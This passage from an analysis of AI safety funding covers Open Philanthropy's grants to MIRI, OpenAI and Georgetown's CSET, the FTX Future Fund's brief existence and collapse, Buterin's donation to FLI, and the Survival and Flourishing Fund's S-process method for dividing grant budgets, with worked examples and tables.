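| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 3% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1% | $1,000,000 |

Between 2018 and 2021 the number of applicants more than doubled, while the number of fellows fell. As in FLI's 2015 competition, the number of applicants was a poor guide to how much money was needed. Money didn't limit the size of the 2021 class, since Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded more than four fellows. Another donor could have helped by funding good applicants whom Open Philanthropy had rejected, but a donation to the same programme would probably not have added any fellows. The 2022 class had eleven fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*.

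### Grants to MIRI, despite doubts about its research

In September 2016, MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had received to date (MIRI 2016). Four years earlier, Karnofsky had declined to recommend MIRI. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research and published them along with the grant.

Most of MIRI's work was on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an idealised machine should reason and make decisions. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has the computing power to check, such as whether some very distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI justified this work by arguing that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes when designing one, and that even small mistakes in a very advanced system could be catastrophic.

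To assess this work, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Technical advisers Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Chris Olah reviewed the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also served as outside reviewers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They agreed strongly that the theory was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

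MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy couldn't use the reviews to tell good research from bad. But Open Philanthropy had no compelling alternative, because very few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.

MIRI ran on about $2 million a year and, by its own estimate, had plenty of room for more funding. Nate Soares, its executive director, said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if he had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. MIRI also wanted another $5 million for research prizes. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but declined because it had doubts about the research. Although MIRI's work was extremely neglected, Open Philanthropy, the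 largest funder in the field, thought an additional dollar would do more good in other kinds of research.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because its doubts might be mistaken. If they were, the gift could be very valuable, since MIRI's unusual research was less likely than other work to attract traditional funders. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise that MIRI had written at length, as early as 2001, about the problem of giving machines the right goals. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the many hours they had spent on the review.

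In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outside researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on probabilities for mathematical statements. The machine learning community regarded this researcher as outstanding. The views of its other advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a better-established chance that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable. This is a reasonable way to fund high-risk research, but it made the income of one of the field's oldest organisations depend heavily on one anonymous reviewer's opinion.

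Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. If it kept to that share at every renewal, it would give more when other donors gave more, much as a matching donor does. But the amount was fixed for three years, so in the meantime a small donor's gift added to MIRI's income without changing Open Philanthropy's grant. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave another $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the recommendation of a separate committee that advised it on effective altruism organisations.

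### $30 million for OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. In March 2017 it announced $30 million in general support for OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought OpenAI might be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived early, and would then have far more influence than any group working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for safety research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's budget, but it worried less about this with OpenAI than with most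 recipients in the field because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have been getting public support for its claim to be a safety project in return for the board seat. A defender of the grant later replied that new organisations routinely offer board seats to major supporters, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and wasn't trying to sell it a seat.

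The more serious criticism is that Open Philanthropy helped OpenAI, which went on to lead the race to build more capable AI. How much it helped depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money. The same defender, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought that OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company a little sooner. Its original backers, who had spoken of giving up to $1 billion, might also have given more.

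Critics doubted that the $1 billion was a firm commitment. One rough estimate put OpenAI's costs at about $9 million a year, so the $30 million grant could have paid for more than three years. Frontier research is also uncertain, and a laboratory that can afford more large experiments is more likely to get an impressive result that attracts the next investor. Both sides could be partly right. If other backers would have replaced two-thirds of the grant, OpenAI still had $10 million more than it would otherwise have had, which could pay for about a year's work at the time.

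Karnofsky later agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. The grant was therefore justified only if the board seat did enough good to outweigh any acceleration. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors, including Karnofsky, so his vote mattered. According to the defender, Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but outsiders can't easily tell what they would have done without him.

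Open Philanthropy had planned a detailed review at the end of the three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. A reader who later searched for a published version couldn't find one. Open Philanthropy hadn't promised to publish it, but the case for the grant depended almost entirely on the partnership influencing OpenAI, and other donors had a strong interest in knowing whether it had.

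### A think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy found policy research harder to support than technical research. In 2017, Dewey said he wasn't sure how to build the field, because no academic discipline already contained people who understood machine learning, geopolitics and the history of technology. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy turned to people from the national security world by granting $55 million over five years for a new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

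Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning behind the grant. National security officials often focused on staying ahead in technology, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage a dangerous race. Better advice might change that focus. The centre's director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy believed that officials respected him. It also saw several risks: useful advice might be impossible so early, the centre might prompt premature regulation, and the plan depended heavily on Matheny.

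CSET later said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. The money had created a working institution, though the number of reports doesn't show whether any official made a better decision.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million over three years. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes an earlier grant to the centre of $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy's large gift may have attracted this money by showing that the centre would survive, but Hewlett's grant was only about 2% of what Open Philanthropy committed.

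At $11 million a year, the original Georgetown grant was nearly five times the combined budgets of MIRI and FHI before 2015. A donor who counted it as AI safety spending would have thought the field much less neglected than before, even though technical researchers would have found it no easier to get paid work.

### How early grants steer a field

Dewey described starting a research field as a chicken-and-egg problem. A new field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet. A funder who pays for these in an almost empty field also strongly influences what the field becomes.

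A grant to a university department determines where newcomers will learn the subject. MIRI was outside academia, and FHI did much of its work in philosophy. Open Philanthropy put most of its academic money into computer science, at Berkeley and in Montreal, where it made a large grant to the leading machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. After that, a student who wanted to test neural networks would probably have found a supervisor more easily than a student with a new theory of rational agents.

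A funder's standards also affect which methods researchers take seriously. Dewey named two technical priorities, teaching machines what people want and keeping systems reliable in situations their training didn't cover. A major test for any project was whether it would be useful if machines as capable as people arrived within about 20 years. This test favours research on existing kinds of AI, because a new theory might not be ready in time. MIRI's work had done badly when Open Philanthropy's advisers applied a similar test.

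The effects of a grant can grow as students become experts. Suppose a funder thinks two approaches are equally promising but funds the first because it happens to know a professor who works on it. She trains two doctoral students a year. After five years, ten more people can review papers, hire staff and advise the funder on the first approach, while the second has no new experts. When the funder next asks experts which approach is better, they will probably choose the first, even if nobody has given the second a fair trial.

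Open Philanthropy knew about this danger. It supported MIRI partly because it believed a field needs people who think differently, and MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard methods. But MIRI's $500,000 was less than a tenth of the Berkeley grant, and it came with a statement, which other donors could read, that the research was probably not very useful.

### Would machine learning have taken over anyway?

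The field moved away from theory. A 2026 attempt to measure the change sorts 323 dated events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as new organisations, papers, grants and laws, into 18 lines of research. Foundational theory and strategy fell from 67% of the events up to 2013 to 6% of those since 2024, while technical work on AI systems rose to about 60%.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The first period contains only nine events, so 67% means six events. The compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly, so the counts partly reflect search effort. The list doesn't separately record who received each grant, which makes it hard to trace a grant to later research. The compiler acknowledges that the explanations for the changes are their own interpretation.

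The same data set also includes counts of papers found by keyword search on a preprint server, and these counts give some reason to doubt that grants drove the change. The number of papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the listed grants for this work total only about $1 million. AI companies did much of the best-known research themselves, and the salaries they paid don't appear as grants.

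Learning from human feedback has a similar history. People compare or rate a system's behaviour, and the system learns from their judgements. OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together in 2017, and it later became a standard part of training commercial language models. Dewey praised the project but said that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it or playing a direct role. Open Philanthropy did have some indirect connection, since it had just given OpenAI general support and the research was related to the ideas of Christiano, one of its advisers.

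MIRI, perhaps the most telling case, announced its own machine learning research programme in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. MIRI had been talking to Open Philanthropy for years and may have guessed what a funder would like, but the success of deep learning was already a good reason to change direction.

Most of the shift would therefore probably have happened without these grants by around 2020 at the latest, when large language models made machine learning impossible to ignore. The grants more likely changed when the shift started and who was ready for it. A student who began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 could have been an experienced safety researcher by 2020, while one who waited for the language models would have needed several more years. If Open Philanthropy was right that transformative AI might come early, those years could matter a great deal.

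Open Philanthropy's grant decisions may have had a larger effect on the approaches it turned down. With the extra $1.5 million a year, MIRI could have hired four to six researchers in a field where very few people worked on theory. Companies had commercial reasons to study neural networks but much less reason to pay for a mathematical theory of ideal agents, so that work was more likely to go unfunded if a philanthropist turned it down.

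### One large funder and its personal ties

By one count, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, including $30 million for OpenAI, and reached $81.7 million in 2021. Critics worried that so much depended on the judgement of a few people. If those people misjudged a line of research, it might get no money. Researchers who relied on Open Philanthropy for funding might hesitate to criticise it, or might choose projects to please it.

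Open Philanthropy's best reply was that it hadn't pushed anyone out. Karnofsky had looked for other large funders in 2016 and found none, so without his grants the field would probably have had one fewer large donor and no replacement. But this answers only the complaint that Open Philanthropy gave too much. A donor who accepted it could still think the field needed a second funder with different advisers, even if Open Philanthropy could pay for every project it liked. That donor couldn't have seen this need in the spending totals, which were rising quickly.

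Critics also pointed to personal connections. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI when it received its $30 million, and both advised Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this in its announcement. Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Georgetown centre, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

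Karnofsky thought close connections were an advantage. In 2016 he argued that a careless funder could easily do harm in this field, for example by provoking exaggerated news stories or annoying leading researchers, and that one of the best protections was to know the people who had thought hardest about the subject.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers judge it for themselves, but it doesn't replace an independent opinion. Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviews for its $500,000 grant to MIRI and published most of its conclusions. It consulted its advisers and other organisations about its $30 million grant to OpenAI, but wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". The two grants raised different questions, and a professor couldn't review a board seat the way they would review a paper. Still, outsiders had less chance to check the OpenAI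 grant, although it was sixty times larger and involved closer personal ties.

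## 2022: the FTX Future Fund arrives and collapses

In 2016, Karnofsky could find no other private funder of Open Philanthropy's size. Five years later, there seemed to be one in Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, who owned most of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried intended to give away most of his fortune, much of it to protect humanity's future. In February 2022 they opened the FTX Future Fund, which could in principle spend $1 billion in its first year. It closed in less than nine months and left many promised grants unpaid.

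### The funding overhang

Before the fund opened, many people in effective altruism already believed that their causes had more money than good projects, a surplus they called a "funding overhang". The main figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), in which Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism as a whole. They were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total.

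| Donors | Committed money, July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 billion |
| FTX's founders and colleagues | $16.5 billion |
| GiveWell's other donors, counting future gifts | $3.3 billion |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2.0 billion |
| Everyone else | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $46.1 billion |

Todd warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. In a later talk that year, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about $9 billion to $230 billion. The total covers every cause, but he thought the surplus was largest in work on the long-term future, including AI safety.

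Todd illustrated the overhang with partly invented numbers. A fortune of $50 billion can pay out 2% a year, or $1 billion, without shrinking. If donors employed 30% of the movement's 7,500 active members at $100,000 each, they would spend $225 million a year and have $775 million left over. The same calculation for 2015 gives a surplus of $125 million. Donors could also pay people outside the movement, such as university researchers, but Todd thought they would then miss some especially good opportunities.

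He believed the field lacked people who could think of large projects, run them, or judge grants. He would typically have given up a donor of at least $3 million a year, and often one of more than $10 million, to gain one person well suited to such a job. Donors to biosecurity could pay existing specialists, but AI safety had lacked such a community, so donors took longer to find uses for their money there.

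### The fund's first months

The FTX Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on AI with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, ran it. He and his colleagues wanted to test ways of giving away large sums quickly, including regranting and an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes budgets of about $250,000 to a few million dollars for part-time grantmakers, beginning with a group of 21. By April the programme had more than 100 of them, some with budgets as small as $100,000. The fund's staff usually answered their recommendations within 72 hours and checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest.

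The FTX Future Fund published its totals in a first update that June.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Chosen by the fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All (rounded separately) | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

In under four months, the fund promised AI projects about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical AI safety in all of 2021, by the count given earlier. Another $34 million went to effective altruism in general, and some of that probably helped people who would later work on AI.

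Regranting produced 60 of the 76 AI grants. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were under $50,000, and those 110 totaled only about $2 million. A large foundation would struggle to find and assess so many small projects, so this money was the most likely to reach people nobody else would have funded. Grants chosen by the staff themselves made up more than half of the $132 million. The staff expected these grants to be good, but thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and they wrote that their experience matched these expectations.

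The open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted about 4% of them. Its staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected. Some readers of the fund's update said three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to plan a new project. Another reader, who followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, had heard of the call only after it closed. FLI's applicants had made similar complaints in 2015, when they had five weeks. The many rejections are therefore weak evidence about what a slower search would have found.

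### What other donors and charities did

Advice to donors had changed before the fund made any grants. Todd called FTX's success arguably a huge vindication of "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. But he thought the growing funding surplus made the next such donor less valuable, and he encouraged people already earning to give to consider switching to direct work. He made an exception for donors who could find small projects that Open Philanthropy had no time for. Some small donors concluded, more gloomily, that a few billionaires would now do most of the good.

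After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy said that without the FTX Foundation's money it would have to consider a substantially larger set of projects than before. Some of these projects were new, but Open Philanthropy had presumably been leaving others to FTX. To that extent, the Future Fund had replaced money that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent, and Open Philanthropy had kept more for its other grants.

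The fund encouraged charities to be ambitious and said it was particularly keen on projects that could grow enormously. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a member of the fund's team, called for "judicious ambition". An organisation that took this advice might sign a lease and hire five people with only a one-year grant, expecting the fund to renew the grant.

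Some of the optimism had faded by the summer. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, published in July 2022, Todd gave up the term. He argued that extra money had always been useful and only its value had changed, so it was clearer to talk about a funding bar that rises and falls. He thought a twofold change in the bar would affect few decisions, but a fivefold or tenfold change, like the one he saw between 2015 and 2021, was worth announcing. "Funding bar" is a better description than "overhang", which suggests that there is nothing useful left to fund.

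### November 2022

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the team's open letter, which said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Some grantees had been promised money that hadn't arrived. Others had the money but were afraid to spend it in case of a *clawback*, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers earlier payments to repay creditors. Still others thought it might be wrong to keep money that could belong to FTX's customers.

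Open Philanthropy announced an emergency programme for grantees affected by the collapse in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. People working on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism could apply if they had lost promised money or wanted to set aside what they had received. The form was short, and applicants could reuse what they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications by its usual standard, with some weight given to stability, and expected to turn down a possibly sizeable fraction.

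One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could instead guarantee to cover any clawbacks, which might cost little and would let people get on with their work. Another answered that a guarantee could encourage lawsuits, because an estate gains nothing by suing a graduate student with no savings but might well sue if a large foundation had agreed to pay. Open Philanthropy said it didn't expect to offer guarantees.

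### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy directed no money that was held in FTX, but in November it paused most new commitments to its "longtermist" causes (AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism), which aim to protect the long-term future. It kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy was raising its bar for grants because FTX's grantees would now be asking for money, its own capital had shrunk, and the number of people doing this work was growing. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022.

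Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more for a year or so instead. They argued that the field had the same researchers and ideas as before but much less money, so an extra dollar should do more good than usual. They were right if the shortage was temporary, because a funder that expects to lower its bar next year should already accept some projects it would otherwise reject. Open Philanthropy, however, planned for a lasting shortage. Other readers doubted that every project FTX had funded deserved to continue, and suggested three months' funding to help people move on.

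*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set its new funding bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, plus some by FTX's funders, by asking which of two grants they would choose if they could make only one. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, since a project's first million dollars could be worth much more than its second. They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year. With investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, a foundation that spends about 8% of its initial capital every year runs out in 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% runs out in 50. Open Philanthropy chose a rate that it could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies about 4%.

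About 40% of its recent grantmaking, by dollar value, would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have passed was 55%. He didn't think the other 45% had been bad grants, and he admitted that the exercise was messy and relied heavily on intuition.

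A donor who looked only at total spending would not have seen any of this. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and expected to exceed $700 million in 2023. Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. By the neglectedness formula, Open Philanthropy's causes were at least as crowded as before, even though good projects now had a much harder time getting money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of those causes.

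Suppose a foundation funds 50 projects at $1 million each. A new fund arrives with $30 million a year, and 30 more projects start. When the fund fails, 80 projects compete for the foundation's $50 million. If some of the new projects are better than the weakest of the original 50, the foundation's bar for funding ends up higher than it was before the fund existed, even though the foundation is spending the same amount.

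Open Philanthropy's ranking would have been very useful to other donors, who could have started with the projects just below its bar. Several organisations volunteered to have their ratings made public. Other commenters worried that people would treat a low rating for one grant as a judgement of the whole organisation. Karnofsky gave percentages but no list, so small donors could not tell which good projects lacked money.

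### Pledged, available and spent money

FTX's money looks very different depending on which figure a donor uses.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| FTX wealth in Todd's estimate of committed money, July 2021 | $16.5 billion |
| The most the Future Fund thought it could give in 2022 | $1 billion |
| The least it planned to give in 2022 | $100 million |
| Its grants and investments by mid-June 2022 | $132 million |
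| The part of those for AI | $20 million |

Pledged money is what a donor intends to give eventually, while available money is what they could turn into cash and give now. Only spent money pays researchers' salaries, and even the $132 million may include grants that the fund never finished paying. The AI grants came to about 0.1% of the wealth that Todd had counted a year earlier. Some of that gap was normal for a new fund, but donors who took the $16.5 billion as a sign that AI safety was well funded were counting money that had mostly not been given yet.

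Todd distinguished donors' wealth from their spending. He preferred to measure growth by wealth because it determines how much donors can spend in the long run, which is reasonable if the wealth lasts. He also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, that its founders couldn't sell a large part of their shares without crashing the price, and that technology shares and cryptocurrencies were fairly likely to fall soon. He advised individual donors to hold investments that wouldn't fall along with Facebook and FTX. But his total still counted almost all of this wealth at its current price.

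In his illustration, $46.1 billion yields 2% a year, or $922 million, which is $697 million more than the $225 million in salaries. Removing FTX and halving Good Ventures' wealth lowers the total to about $18.4 billion and cuts the surplus by roughly 80%, to about $142 million. The method still shows a surplus at a time when Open Philanthropy was preparing to reject projects like those it had just been funding. A donor therefore can't judge whether good work lacks money by comparing investment income with the cost of salaries.

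Discounting risky pledges would have helped, but not enough. An 80% chance of receiving $1 million has an expected value of $800,000, but the charity will get either all of it or nothing and has to plan for both. Charities also couldn't rely on one big donor to make up for another's losses. Good Ventures and FTX's founders accounted for 85% of Todd's total, and both lost money in the same year.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

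A very large gift of cryptocurrency from 2021 survived the crash much better. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, the creators of several joke currencies sent Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, huge quantities of their coins as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell them. The coins were worth about $13 billion at their peak. In May 2021 he began selling them and giving the money away. MIRI received 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency and one of the most widely traded.

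FLI, the charity that had distributed Musk's $10 million, received a far larger gift. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported its size nearly three years later, when FLI had only about two dozen employees. InfluenceWatch, in *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, gives a headline value of $665.8 million and says most of the gift became an endowment.

| FLI's money | Amount |
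|---|---|
| Headline value of Buterin's gift | $665.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, 2021 | $549.5 million |
| Total assets, 2021 | $537.1 million |
| Grants to charitable organisations, 2022 | $372.7 million |
| Net assets at the end of 2022 | $11.6 million |
| Grants to charitable organisations, 2023 | $9.9 million |

Even if all of FLI's 2021 revenue had come from Buterin, his gift would have brought in only 83% of its headline value. The price of a little-traded coin applies to small sales, and a charity that sells a huge quantity will probably push the price down.

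The 2022 grants are harder to interpret. The $372.7 million in the Future of Life Institute's accounts may not show a donor that other groups in the field had become rich, because much of it probably went to other charities to invest. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* confirms that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and FLI held far too little at the end of 2022 to be keeping a large one itself, so other charities probably hold it. FLI's ordinary income and costs that year also leave about $150 million of its earlier assets unexplained. Falling cryptocurrency prices may account for much of that.

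FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, less than 3% of the gift's headline value. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants, and received $45.2 million in contributions.

Buterin's coins were at least as volatile as FTX's shares, but he gave them away unconditionally, so later changes in his wealth couldn't affect the gift. FTX's founders kept their shares and promised to give in future. This difference in ownership mattered more to charities than the size of either fortune. Both headline figures were also misleading for donors judging how crowded AI safety was, because an endowment that pays out slowly adds little to the field's spending in any one year.

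### The shortage of projects and staff

The people who spoke of a surplus had good evidence at the time. Berger wrote that the size and number of good opportunities had historically limited Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending more than money had. The Future Fund was authorized to spend up to $1 billion and its staff were eager to do so, but it turned down about 96% of the applications to its open call. In 2021, another $10 million would probably have done less for AI safety than two or three people who could lead a research team.

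The weak part of Todd's argument was his forecast that the overhang would last at least five more years. Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy was raising its bar for grants. His advice to train as a grantmaker or research leader held up well, because a field needs such people however much funding it has. His suggestion that donors consider leaving well-paid jobs looked worse by 2023, when those donors could have funded some of the projects that Open Philanthropy no longer would. By then AI safety could also use more money than in 2021. Berger thought that Open Philanthropy's longtermist causes had matured over the past few years and could now absorb more, probably in part because donors had trained people and started organisations when funding was plentiful.

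## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for dividing money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses numerical estimates to make the kind of comparison between grants that Open Philanthropy's staff made when they set their 2023 bar. Several outside evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant organisation, and software divides the money according to their estimates.

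Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main early donors, has financed SFF since it started in 2019. SFF organises the grant rounds, and he decides whether to follow its recommendations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable funding platform, lists yearly totals from SFF's home page of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. SFF puts the total since 2019 at about $216 million, which leaves about $43 million for its first four years. Other funders supplied some of this money. Tallinn's stated priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, and ways to use it well, such as tools that help people think.

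### How the software divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, where "S" stands for "simulation". *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits it to Tallinn, SFF board member Andrew Critch, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure.

For each application, each evaluator draws a curve showing the value of each additional dollar to the organisation, from the first dollar to the point where more money would be useless. Only the proportions matter, so an evaluator who multiplied every value by ten would recommend the same grants. The evaluators then read each other's notes, argue, and revise their curves. Software distributes the budget in small steps, each going to the organisation where the next dollar is worth most.

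Suppose there is one evaluator and a budget of $800,000. The evaluator thinks organisation A's first dollar is worth 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls evenly to zero at $1 million. Organisation B's first dollar is worth 6, and the value falls evenly to zero at $600,000. The software gives A the first $400,000, because up to that point A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. It then splits the remaining $400,000 equally, because the next dollar is now worth the same at both organisations and each extra $100,000 lowers that value by 1 at either.

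| Total given to the two organisations | A | B | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | nothing | 6 |
| $800,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | 4 |
| $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | 3 |
| $1,100,000 | $750,000 | $350,000 | 2.5 |

With $800,000, A gets $600,000 and B gets $200,000. Moving money between them would gain nothing because the last dollar is worth 4 at both, and that value is the round's funding bar.

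Now suppose an outside donor gives A $300,000 before the round and the evaluator knows about it. The two organisations together end up with $1.1 million, as in the last row. A and B each get $150,000 more than they would have without the gift. Half of the gift in effect goes to B, because SFF cuts its grant to A from $600,000 to $450,000 and gives B the difference.

If the donor waits until the round is over, A ends up with $900,000 and B with $200,000. A donor who cares only about A would prefer this. The result is worse by the evaluator's estimates, because the $300,000 then adds 750,000 units of good instead of 975,000. That donor therefore has the same reason GiveWell's donors had to hide a planned gift.

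Displacement is larger when more organisations are in the round. If ten organisations with equally steep curves received money, A would keep a tenth of the outside gift. With 88, the number of grants SFF recommended in 2025, A would keep about $3,400. Real curves differ in steepness, and evaluators don't hear about every gift, so the true figure is surely higher. But a small donor's gift shortly before an SFF round may not increase the organisation's budget by the full amount.

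Outside donors can use the same curves to decide where to give after a round. In the example, the next $200,000 should go equally to A and B. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) makes such recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn gave. Open Philanthropy had published no such list in 2023.

### When evaluators disagree

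SFF's rounds have several evaluators, and the funder draws a curve for each of them too. The curve shows how much he values the first dollar he gives on that person's advice and how quickly the value falls as he gives more. Each increment of money goes to the best remaining choice of the evaluator whose next dollar the funder values most.

Suppose Priya holds the views in the example above, and also thinks a third organisation, C, is worthless. Tom thinks A is worthless, rates B as Priya does, and thinks C is as good as B. The funder trusts them equally, so each directs $400,000. Priya gives all of hers to A, and Tom divides his between B and C. The table compares this division with the one that a simple average of their curves would produce.

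| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator directs half the money | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The software uses the average of their curves | $440,000 | $320,000 | $40,000 |

C does well only if someone who believes in it controls some money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the method favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects they all agree on. This suits a field where nobody knows which research will matter. It also means evaluators who think a project is harmful can argue against it but can't outvote its supporter.

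The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now uses both methods. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves and directs some money of its own. The announcement also breaks down each grant by the group of evaluators, or "track", that recommended it.

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
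|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI, a research non-profit | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI got 97% of its money from one track, while FAR AI got most of its grant from the average. A foundation with a single committee would usually have announced only the totals. An evaluator's zero is harder to interpret, because evaluators give nothing even to an organisation they like if others have already funded it to the level they wanted.

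### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In 2025, twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million. About 86% was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and about $2.5 million was for biosecurity. The rest went to subjects such as fertility, forecasting and longevity.

The 2026 main round was much bigger. By mid-October, after some downward revisions, SFF was recommending $63.13 million across 115 grants, with $34.10 million coming from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn had been the only funder in 2025. SFF's 2021 announcement mentions three funders, although Manifund calls the 2026 round SFF's first with more than one.

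SFF had expected to give away much less in both years.

| Track | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
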